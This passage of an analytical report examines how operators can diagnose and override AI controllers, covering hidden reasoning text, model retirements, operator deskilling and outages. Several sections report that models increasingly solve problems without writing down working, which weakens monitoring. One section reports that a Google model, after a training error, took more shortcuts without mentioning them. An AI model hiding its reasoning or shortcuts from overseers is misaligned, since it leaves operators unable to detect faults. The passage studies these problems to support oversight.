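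Vermont's hospital association supported H.160. AdvaMed opposed it, as did *Opposition to H.160* (Wilcox, 2026), written for the patient group Patients Rising. The bill never left the House commerce committee. At the hearing on 19 March 2026, the committee's chair, Michael Marcotte, who also sponsored the bill, said that it had missed that year's deadline for moving forward and that the committee should push for it the next year. He suggested requiring outside repairers to be qualified and protecting manufacturers from liability for others' work, according to Golden Dome VT. A qualification requirement would answer much of Leventhal's objection without letting manufacturers decide who is qualified.

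### Comparing the two risks

A manufacturer that refuses a service key avoids the risk that an outsider will use it badly, but makes some patients wait longer for a working machine. Granting access makes patients safer on balance if

days of waiting saved × risk of serious harm per day > increase in the chance of a bad repair × risk of serious harm from a bad repair.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access shortens the wait for a ventilator repair by nine days. In a small hospital with no spare, each day without the machine carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of serious harm, so access avoids a 0.18 per cent risk. If one bad repair in 20 seriously harms a patient, access is safer unless it raises the share of bad repairs by more than 3.6 percentage points. In a large hospital with plenty of spares, the daily risk might be 1 in 100,000, and an increase of more than 0.18 points would outweigh the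 benefit. Whether a rule on access protects or endangers patients can therefore depend on whether the hospital has spare ventilators.

Wider access to manuals could also reduce risk. Biomedical technicians who cannot get a manual sometimes look for one on online forums, where the copy may be out of date. A technician who works from the current official manual should make fewer mistakes than one who works from an old copy.

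Nobody has published real numbers comparing outside servicing of ventilators or scanners with the manufacturers' own. The FDA said in 2018 that manufacturers, hospitals and independent companies had or could collect most of the data for such a comparison, including how many devices they serviced and how often problems followed. If a vendor of a high-hazard AI system withholds access on safety grounds, it could reasonably be required to produce the same figures, showing how often outsiders' changes go wrong compared with its own and how long operators wait for its help.

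## What AI vendors cannot explain, do not share, or change

Deere had a database of known faults and ventilator manufacturers had service manuals, so a law or a court could order them to share both. The same order would achieve less with an AI vendor, because nobody knows all the ways a learned model can fail, so nobody can write a complete fault manual for it. Vendors also don't show customers the reasoning text that their models write while working on a problem. What operators already know can become outdated too, because a procedure they tested on one version of a model may not work on the next.

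### Why a learned model has no fault codes

A tractor's ECU can report a fault because an engineer expected it. The engineer might decide that a working sensor always returns between 0.5 and 4.5 volts, and program the unit to store a specific code when the voltage is outside that range. The manual then lists the code, its likely causes and the tests to run.

Developers of learned models train them instead of writing rules like this. Training adjusts a model's weights, which can number in the billions, until its outputs on a set of examples are good enough. If the water-works controller is a learned model, no line of its program links a full tank to a slower pump speed. That behaviour comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights shape what the controller does in other situations. The developer could hand over every weight and still be unable to supply a schematic showing which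 ones slow the pumps.

The software around a model does return error codes when a request fails. In Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, code 400 means that the request contained a setting the model does not accept. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, code 404 means that the company has retired the model. But if the controller relies on a stuck sensor and recommends a quarter of the normal pump speed, the request succeeds and the software returns no error code.

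### What logs and interpretability tools can show

A log can still help an operator if it records the inputs, the model version, the settings and the output. With that log and access to the same model, a technician at the water works could test why the pumps slowed:

1. She takes the inputs from the moment the pumps slowed and sends them to the model again several times, to see how much its output varies by itself.
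2. She changes the tank level from "full" to 40 per cent and leaves everything else as it was.
3. If the recommended speed rises, the model was relying on the level reading, and she checks the sensor.
4. If the speed stays low, she restores the level and changes the inlet pressure instead.

The test isn't conclusive, because two inputs may matter only in combination. But it can distinguish between the two explanations she cares about without anyone having to understand the model's weights. Someone has to prepare the test in advance for her to finish it within 20 minutes, and it works only while the same version of the model is available.

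Interpretability tools examine what happens inside the model. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that accompany a concept, such as a full tank, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. This takes specialist skills and access to the model's internals. Customers of a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers, do not have that access. Finding one pattern also doesn't show which others contributed to the output. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes many techniques across the field of monitoring as new and their limits as poorly understood.

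Language models, the kind behind chatbots and most AI agents, offer another source of evidence. They usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an overseer who can see these steps can read them as working notes. The notes' value depends on how much of the work the model has to write down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and results on maths problems may not carry over to diagnosing faults in a plant. Still, a model that can do this much unwritten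 work could misdiagnose a fault and leave no trace of the mistake in its notes.

### The reasoning text that vendors withhold

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge customers for the reasoning text their hosted models write, and none of them shows it in full. OpenAI says that it does not expose the raw text, and that developers may have to verify their organisation to get summaries from its latest models. Anthropic's summaries come from a different model than the one the customer is using. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.5, recommends reading summaries to understand failures, so Google treats them as a diagnostic.

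| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Readable summary | If the customer asks | If the customer asks, on current models | If the customer asks |
| Encrypted copy | When OpenAI does not store the conversation | With every block of reasoning | With every block of reasoning |
| Reason for hiding the text | "Safety" | "Preventing misuse" | None in its guide |

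The customer cannot read the encrypted copy but can send it back so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Asking the model to explain itself may not help either. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse requests meant to draw out their internal reasoning in the answer, and it has a refusal category for this, "reasoning_extraction".

Anthropic has narrowed access to its models' reasoning over time. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, customers get an empty reasoning block unless they ask for the summary. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, so a developer whose debugging procedure relied on the full text could not keep it by staying with the old model.

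### Distillation as a reason for secrecy

The vendors refer to "safety" and "preventing misuse" but say little about the harm they have in mind. OpenAI's phrase comes from an older guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which does not elaborate. The company is more specific about a related rule, which it calls one of its "safeguards against distillation". Under this rule, its service removes earlier reasoning from a conversation if the customer switches to another family of models, a less capable model or another organisation.

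Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A competitor can train a model to imitate another using only its answers, but the full reasoning is much more useful for training because it also includes the steps that led to each answer. OpenAI does not say that it hides the reasoning to prevent distillation, but that is probably a large part of why it does.

This argument for secrecy is stronger than Deere's, because Deere could share its repair tool without revealing its source code. With a language model, the text that would help an operator find a fault is the same text a competitor would copy.

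The argument is weaker when an operator needs the reasoning text from one night to investigate a single failure, because a competitor would need that text in bulk. Anthropic already decrypts the encrypted copies on its servers when a customer sends them back, so it might be able to decrypt one for an investigator if the operator had kept the copy from the night of the accident. Anthropic does not offer this in its guide, and it would have to remain able to decrypt old copies after it retired the model.

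### Developers' complaints about debugging

Developers have complained to all three companies about missing or shortened reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that he opened the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to inspect the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature but no text. He took Anthropic's documentation to mean that customers needed an enterprise agreement to get the full output. If so, large customers could negotiate for a diagnostic that a small water works could not get.

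Summaries can also fail to arrive. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported asking for summaries and getting none. This happened more often in long conversations and when the model used tools (other software it can operate) before answering. OpenAI said it had reversed the change responsible, but some developers still had the problem. Someone later replied that missing summaries were "known and expected" under some conditions and suggested leaving out the tools. That wouldn't help anyone whose AI system controls equipment, because it does so through tools. Anthropic has a milder version of this problem. Some of its models write short progress notes for the person watching, but write fewer during long chains of tool use.

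Other developers lost access to models' reasoning, or to summaries of it, without knowing why. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, JD42 reported that one of OpenAI's summary settings had stopped returning anything, and a reply found OpenAI's documentation inconsistent about that setting. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* reports that summaries suddenly stopped arriving through one method of calling a Gemini model, though another method still returned them, and asks whether Google had changed something. *Massive Regression*, a Google forum thread about the disappearance of Gemini's detailed reasoning from AI Studio, the company's site for developers, drew more than 100 comments.

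Satisfied developers rarely start such threads, so the complaints cannot show how common these problems are. Most came from people writing software, and none describes a delayed override. But they do show that a diagnostic can disappear from a working system without the operator changing anything.

### Whether the full text would solve the problem

Requiring vendors to show the full reasoning would help. If the controller at the water works had written that the tank was full, the operator would know at once to check the level sensor. The model that writes a summary might leave that line out or get it wrong.

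But the full text contains only what the model wrote, which may differ from what produced its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that after a training error penalised a Google model for shortcuts it discussed openly, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The training run was small and not part of any production model, but in a comparable run without that penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

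An operator should therefore treat reasoning text as a lead to check against independent readings. If the text mentions a full tank, the operator has good reason to look at the float gauge. Finding nothing suspicious in the text is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, especially now that models can do more of their work without writing it down.

### How updates and retirements make knowledge expire

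Hosted models change much faster than a tractor's fault codes, which usually keep the same meaning until the farmer changes the tractor's software. Anthropic commits to keeping its current models available for about a year after release, and requests to a model fail once it is retired. Revolv's home hubs also stopped working when Nest shut down their server, but AI vendors retire models routinely.

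Customers can protect themselves from some changes by pinning a version, which means requesting it by its exact name so that they don't receive updates automatically. OpenAI lists dated versions beside undated names, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" beside "gpt-5.5". An operator who chooses the dated name knows which version she has tested, while the undated name can later point to a newer one. Google puts "preview" in the names of some models, so customers can see that they are provisional.

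Pinning cannot keep a model available after its retirement date. It also does not prevent changes to the service around the model, as the developers who lost their summaries found.

Vendors differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. In the first half of 2025 it gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. OpenAI announces shutdown dates for individual models, such as 10 August 2026 for two models whose names end in "chat-latest". DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, gives 14 days. Some cloud companies that sell Claude set their own retirement dates, so two operators using the same model may have different deadlines.

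The operator may not be told directly that a model will be retired. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own service, but a water works that bought a finished controller is the supplier's customer. Make, whose customers connect software services into automated workflows, had to pass on such a warning in 2026. Its *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* said that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. It recommended replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic may retire as early as 17 February 2027, so a customer who followed that advice might have to repeat the work after eight months.

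### Revalidating a controller in 60 days

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, and it recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Suppose a water company has a controller that sends plant readings to Opus 4.5 every 15 minutes and gets back a pump speed. Changing the model's name in the software would not be enough, because the newer model does not accept some of the settings that the controller uses:

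| What the controller does | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off written reasoning to get faster answers | Accepted | Request fails |
| Sets a low "temperature" so that answers vary less | Accepted in older versions of Anthropic's service | Request fails |
| Forces the model to answer by using the pump-speed tool | Accepted | Request fails |

These failures are easy to find because each returns an error code, but differences in how the old and new models control the pumps are harder to find. The new model might slow the pumps earlier when the inlet pressure drops, or respond differently to a stuck sensor. The company's procedures may include instructions on when operators should distrust the controller, and those instructions are based on the old model's mistakes.

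With invented but reasonable durations, the company's work might go like this:

1. The supplier adapts the software and delivers a test version in 14 days, on 7 December.
2. Engineers spend 7 days replaying 60 recorded faults through the new model, until 14 December.
3. For 28 days, until 11 January, the new model runs alongside the old one without controlling the pumps, and engineers compare the two.
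4. The company takes 10 days, until 21 January, to rewrite its procedures and drill every shift.

The company finishes one day before the old model becomes unavailable. If the supplier had passed on Anthropic's notice 10 days late, the company would finish nine days after that date. If engineers found a serious fault on the last day of the comparison and had to repeat it, they would complete the second run on 8 February at the earliest. By then the old model would be gone, so the company would have to use a model it had not finished testing or switch to a fallback.

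A model that passes every test could still fail in use. When a test of *n* independent cases produces no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the new model handles all 60 recorded faults correctly, it could still mishandle up to about 1 in 20. The 28-day comparison gives 28 × 96 = 2,688 recommendations. If none is dangerous, the true rate could still be about 1 in 900, or one dangerous recommendation every nine days. Consecutive pump settings also resemble each other, so the recommendations are not independent and the comparison gives less assurance than this calculation suggests.

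Sixty days may be enough for a company whose chatbot drafts emails, and Anthropic's stated reason for retiring old models, to free computing capacity for new ones, is reasonable. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate and takes models away from researchers. It has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, hopes to make past models available again, and has published a support page for users moving between models. None of this gives an operator the right to run a retired model, so an investigator who wanted to replay a decision made by Opus 4.5 would need Anthropic's help after 22 January.

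### What an operator gains by holding the weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. An operator who keeps a copy of such an open-weight model can test one version, use it for years without having to replace it by a vendor's retirement date, and return to it if an update goes badly. After an accident, she can rerun the same inputs through the same model, and specialists can examine it with interpretability tools. The model also keeps working if the vendor's server or the internet connection fails.

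She can also see the full reasoning text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can return this text from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now. OpenAI could not reliably hide text that a customer's own computer produces, and showing a more capable model's reasoning may carry more risk, so the difference does not show that the safety reason for hiding reasoning is only an excuse.

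An operator gets these benefits only if it holds the weights itself. A customer who rents an open-weight model such as Llama from a cloud company still depends on that company to keep it running, and DigitalOcean's 14-day notice covers such models. The customer can move the same model elsewhere, which is impossible with a retired Claude model, but has two weeks to find computers and repeat at least some of the tests.

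An operator who holds the model's weights also takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do. She needs suitable hardware and people who can maintain it, and she has to learn of new faults and install the fixes herself. A small water works may find this harder than negotiating a longer notice period with its supplier. Security agencies advise buyers to settle contract terms of this sort in advance.

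Having a model's weights is not enough to explain its behaviour. An operator who has them usually still lacks the training data, so she may not know whether it included an example of a stuck level sensor. She can run any number of tests, but she has to choose which situations to test, and the developer cannot give her a complete list of the situations in which the model will fail.

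## How operators lose skill while the AI does the work

Operators keep their skill by using it, and an AI system that works well leaves them little to do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and cockpits long before operators had AI to supervise. Practised skill also can't be obtained by court order, as a vendor's manuals, logs and passwords can.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. They get little practice because take-overs are rare, but they need more skill than on an ordinary day because something is already wrong. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. CISA and its partners now warn of the same loss of skill where AI runs industrial plants.

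### Three kinds of skill an operator can lose

Hand skill is the ability to work the controls smoothly. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new operating level with a few well-timed actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct. If the pressure at the water works swings up and down after an operator takes over, she may not know whether a second fault or her own handling is causing it.

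Diagnostic judgement is the ability to work out from the readings what has gone wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that people acquire the knowledge this requires by acting on a process and seeing the result, and that they recall it more easily the more often they use it. She also reported a worry that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later operators would not have those skills.

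System knowledge is knowledge of a particular installation, such as which valve sticks, why the low-pressure limit is set where it is, and what last year's update changed. A technician can be good at diagnosis in general and still lack it. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase et al., 2025) reviewed 52 human-factors papers and found that people can lose knowledge of a process once they no longer take part in it.

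An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now, and she can't learn that from past practice. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. At the water works, harm comes after 20 minutes, so an operator who hasn't been following the pumps has to act on very little information unless good diagnostics help her catch up faster.

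### What airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. Each pilot flew with different parts of the automation switched off, beside a second pilot who carried out orders but gave no advice.

The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. Flying without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, did not significantly increase their errors during arrival and approach, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both off.

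The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and automatically moves on to the next step. Only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. The pilots lost track of where they were and what came next. They hadn't forgotten how to use the older radio equipment, since fifteen could still tune it.

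The researchers also disabled the failure alerts and introduced three instrument faults, which the pilots found much easier to notice than to handle. All 16 pilots remarked on a lagging altimeter, but 12 still followed it more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight of them triggered it at least four times.

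The study can't prove that these skills had declined, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they flew automated aircraft. There is some evidence that disuse weakened them, since pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). This could mean that following the automation closely preserves judgement, or only that attentive people make better pilots.

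### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on AI comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths in the bowel on screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen doctors took part, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

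Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than the AI may have caused part of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long examinations took. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced, so either they had lost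 more skill than the AI could make up for or the mix of patients had changed.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, lost skill is only one possible explanation. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. An operator taking over from an AI may regain focus within a shift, but would need retraining to regain lost skill.

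*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
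| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to roughly 23 per cent, so the study can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two results may also both be right, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is removed. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations are wrong to expect lost skills to return by themselves when an AI system is withdrawn, but he offers no new data. The Polish study is less reassuring, but it is more relevant here because an operator who has to override an AI system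 that was running an hour ago is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

### Learning a task with AI help

Experienced pilots and doctors had learned their work before the automation arrived. Operators who start afterwards may never learn it properly. Researchers have tested this with randomised trials, which give better evidence of cause.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17 per cent worse in the exam, where nobody had AI. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version of the AI designed as a tutor largely removed the harm.

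*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar reversal over a much shorter time. Participants worked through 12 fraction problems with or without AI, then everyone did three more without it. The AI group solved fewer of the last three and skipped more. Part of the gap may be because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak solvers from the group without AI but kept those who had solved at least three with the AI's help.

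Not every trial finds harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants who had used AI to find the root cause of a problem did no worse afterwards without it, and less educated participants did slightly better. But they were asked follow-up questions about the same problem immediately after the task, which tested their memory of that diagnosis rather than their ability to make a new one.

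None of these trials involved people running a plant, but they support Bainbridge's worry about later generations. They also show that an operator's results with the AI running are a poor guide to what she can do alone, so a supervisor who looks only at those results would miss any gap between the two.

### A model of how much skill an organisation keeps

Employers can pay to keep skills alive. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model how much skill an organisation would choose to keep if it knew exactly how fast skill fades. Their example is a team that looks for errors with the help of an automated checker, which sometimes goes out of service. They assume the following:

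1. The team's evidence about an error is the sum of three amounts: 0.25 for what anyone could see, *K* for the staff's skill and *C* for the strength of the checker. During an outage, *C* is zero.
2. Skill shrinks by 15 per cent each period unless practice or training replaces it. Both cost money and take effect in the next period.
3. The checker is out of service 20 per cent of the time, and an outage usually lasts several periods.
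4. The organisation bears the full cost of every error it misses and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total expected cost.

The share of errors the team finds is then

Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *C*) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 per cent and larger numbers into higher percentages. The 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5 per cent. The table shows what happens when an outage follows a long period in which the checker has worked.

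| Checker | *C* | Skill kept (*K*) | Errors found with checker | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker finds almost every error until the checker fails, and then misses nearly four in five. This happens because extra skill improves detection very little while the strong checker works. Starting from a skill of 0.48, one more unit raises detection by only 0.2 percentage points beside the strong checker, compared with about 10 points beside the weak one. During an outage the same unit would raise detection from 21 to 37 per cent, but outages are too rare to justify building that skill. The organisation therefore stops routine practice altogether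 and keeps only a little training.

This choice is reasonable on average, since the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors over the long run, against 15 per cent with the weak one. But a good average doesn't help a town that has lost its water supply. Gan and Gan calculate that requiring the team to find at least half of all errors during any outage would add about 15 per cent to the costs of the organisation with the strong checker, and nothing for the other two. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the medium checker and 30 per cent of the harm, it finds 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50 per cent if it bears all the harm.

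Retraining staff after a failure doesn't restore their skills in time. Suppose the team needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 per cent each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. The team must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.37, which is 37 per cent more than it needs.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real workplace. The model covers only finding errors, not manual skill. It also assumes that people and the checker supply separate evidence that can be added together. If a better tool instead made expert judgement more valuable, an organisation might keep more skill, not less. The model is most useful for explaining why a well-run company could let its operators' skills fade without anyone making a mistake.

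### When AI writes the software

The same loss can happen at the vendor. Technicians who repair a system usually rely on someone who understands why its software is built as it is. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the programmers hold this understanding in their heads. He called it the program's theory. They can explain how each part relates to the job the program does, why it is there and how to change it safely. Naur thought no code or documentation could fully replace them.

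His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second team took it over to extend it, and had the full code, the documentation and advice from the original programmers. In several important cases the new team proposed patches that would have spoiled the design, while the original programmers saw at once how to make the changes using what was already there.

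When AI writes the code, there may be no original programmers in this sense. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need 1,070 hours, or about 27 working weeks, to read a program of that length.

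Bun is a favourable case because Sumner created the original program and already understood it, and because a translation can keep much of the old design. Engineers can also run the old and new programs side by side and compare the results. A supplier that has AI write a new pump controller from a short description has none of these advantages. If the controller fails, the supplier's engineers may have to start their diagnosis from the same code as the customer's engineers, in which case even a parity rule would give the customer very little.

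The best counterargument is that AI can also explain code and write its manuals. It can read all 535,000 lines and revise the manual after every update, so the water works would not have been left with a manual for last year's software. It can also answer questions at any hour, unlike the documents Naur wrote about. Many human-written systems are poorly documented and their programmers left long ago, so AI-written code with a good AI-written manual could be easier to repair than what operators have now.

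That reply addresses the documentation problem better than the loss of skill. Code shows what a program does, but often not why someone chose a certain pressure limit, so the vendor would have to keep a record of the instructions and decisions behind the code. Someone also needs the skill to notice when an explanation is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which developers who supervised coding agents grew distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple problems. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library. The explanation must also be available during the failure, so an operator who relies on a hosted AI for it should keep a printed or local copy.

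A vendor could settle the question for its own product by planting a fault in a test copy and timing how long an engineer takes to find it, once with AI help and once without.

### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Scheduled manual operation has the most support, though mainly from observational studies. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying practice predicted a precise manual approach better than total flying experience. US rules require recent practice in some jobs. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year.

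Such rules mostly count time or repetitions, but an operator can spend a shift in the control room while the automation does most of the work. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so. A practice schedule for an AI-controlled system should therefore record the hours operators work with the AI off.

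Running a system by hand costs money and can reduce safety. In an invented case, eight operators at the water works each run the pumps by hand for two hours a month, wasting $40 of electricity an hour, or 8 × 2 × 12 × $40 = $7,680 a year. In a hospital, practising without AI may harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found a larger polyp in 31.9 per cent of patients before they had AI and 39.5 per cent when they used it, so practising without it might mean missing such polyps in about 8 more patients in every 100. The AI made no measurable difference for experienced doctors, so their practising without it would probably do patients little harm.

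Simulators avoid these risks. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach how a process behaves, but that training fast reactions required an accurate and therefore expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said their airline training included puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the other pilots, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

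The case for rotating operators rests more on argument than on evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to protect overseers' attention. Moving operators between supervising the AI and doing the work themselves should also preserve skill, although each person gets less practice when more people share a fixed number of manual hours. Rotation between sites could do harm because knowledge of one site's system doesn't transfer to another's, as with the sailors on loan to the USS John S. McCain.

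An organisation has to test people without the AI to find out whether any remedy works. Gan and Gan suggest mixing known errors into sound cases and counting false alarms as well as misses, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. With 100 cases of each kind, the test can distinguish a team that finds half of the errors from one that finds 90 per cent, but it can't detect the skill lost in a single period. A small waterworks has too few operators and recorded faults to reach even that precision, so it would have to pool its tests with other plants that use the same controller.

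## Stop controls and fallbacks that work without the AI

Even a skilled operator can't override an AI system if her controls fail along with it. If the stop button, log-in page or diagnostic screen runs on the same network or software as the AI, one fault can disable both. After stopping the AI, she also needs a fallback, a tested way to keep the service going by hand or with simpler automation.

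### Two outages that disabled the repair tools

Two large internet companies have published accounts of outages in which their engineers lost the tools they needed. Neither company blames an AI system, but operators of AI systems often depend on the same kinds of networks, log-in services and automation.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook and its other services went offline for more than six hours. Facebook (2021) explained the next day what had happened:

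1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres, disconnected all of them.
2. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.
3. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into network addresses, could no longer reach the data centres. By design, they then stopped announcing their location to the internet, so nobody could find them even though they still worked.
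4. The engineers' normal route into the data centres was down, and so was the "out-of-band" network, a separate connection for managing equipment. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they used to investigate outages.
5. The company sent engineers to the data centres. This took extra time because it had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even for someone standing beside it.

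The backbone failure would have taken Facebook offline even if the engineers' internal tools had kept working. But Angelique Medina of ThousandEyes, a firm that monitors internet outages, said in PBS's *Facebook blames massive outage on error during routine maintenance* that the engineers could have ended the outage sooner with working internal access. She asked why so many internal tools shared a single source of failure.

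Facebook considers better everyday security worth the slower recovery. That may be right for a social network, where a few more hours offline rarely endanger anyone, but it would be wrong for the water works, where the hospital loses pressure after 20 minutes. A locked switch in a staffed control room would suit the water works better, because an attacker on the internet cannot reach it and the operator can use it in seconds.

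The second outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that maintained the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One program, the Planner, wrote plans for directing traffic to the database. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran in separate locations and applied the plans.

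One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but then ran into unusual delays. By the time it applied the plan, a second Enactor had installed a much newer one, which the old plan overwrote. The second Enactor then deleted the old plan as part of its routine cleanup, which removed every address for the database in that region. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. Having three copies of the Enactor did not help, because they all followed the same faulty procedure.

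The engineers identified the DNS records as the source after 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m., temporary fixes had restored some internal services and "key internal tooling", which they needed for the rest of the recovery. They had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure.

When the database came back, a second problem appeared. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had so many connections to re-establish that each attempt timed out before it could finish. AWS's engineers had full access to the system but no established procedure for this failure. They tried several measures before they found, at 4:14 a.m., that they could clear the backlog by slowing incoming work and restarting selected machines.

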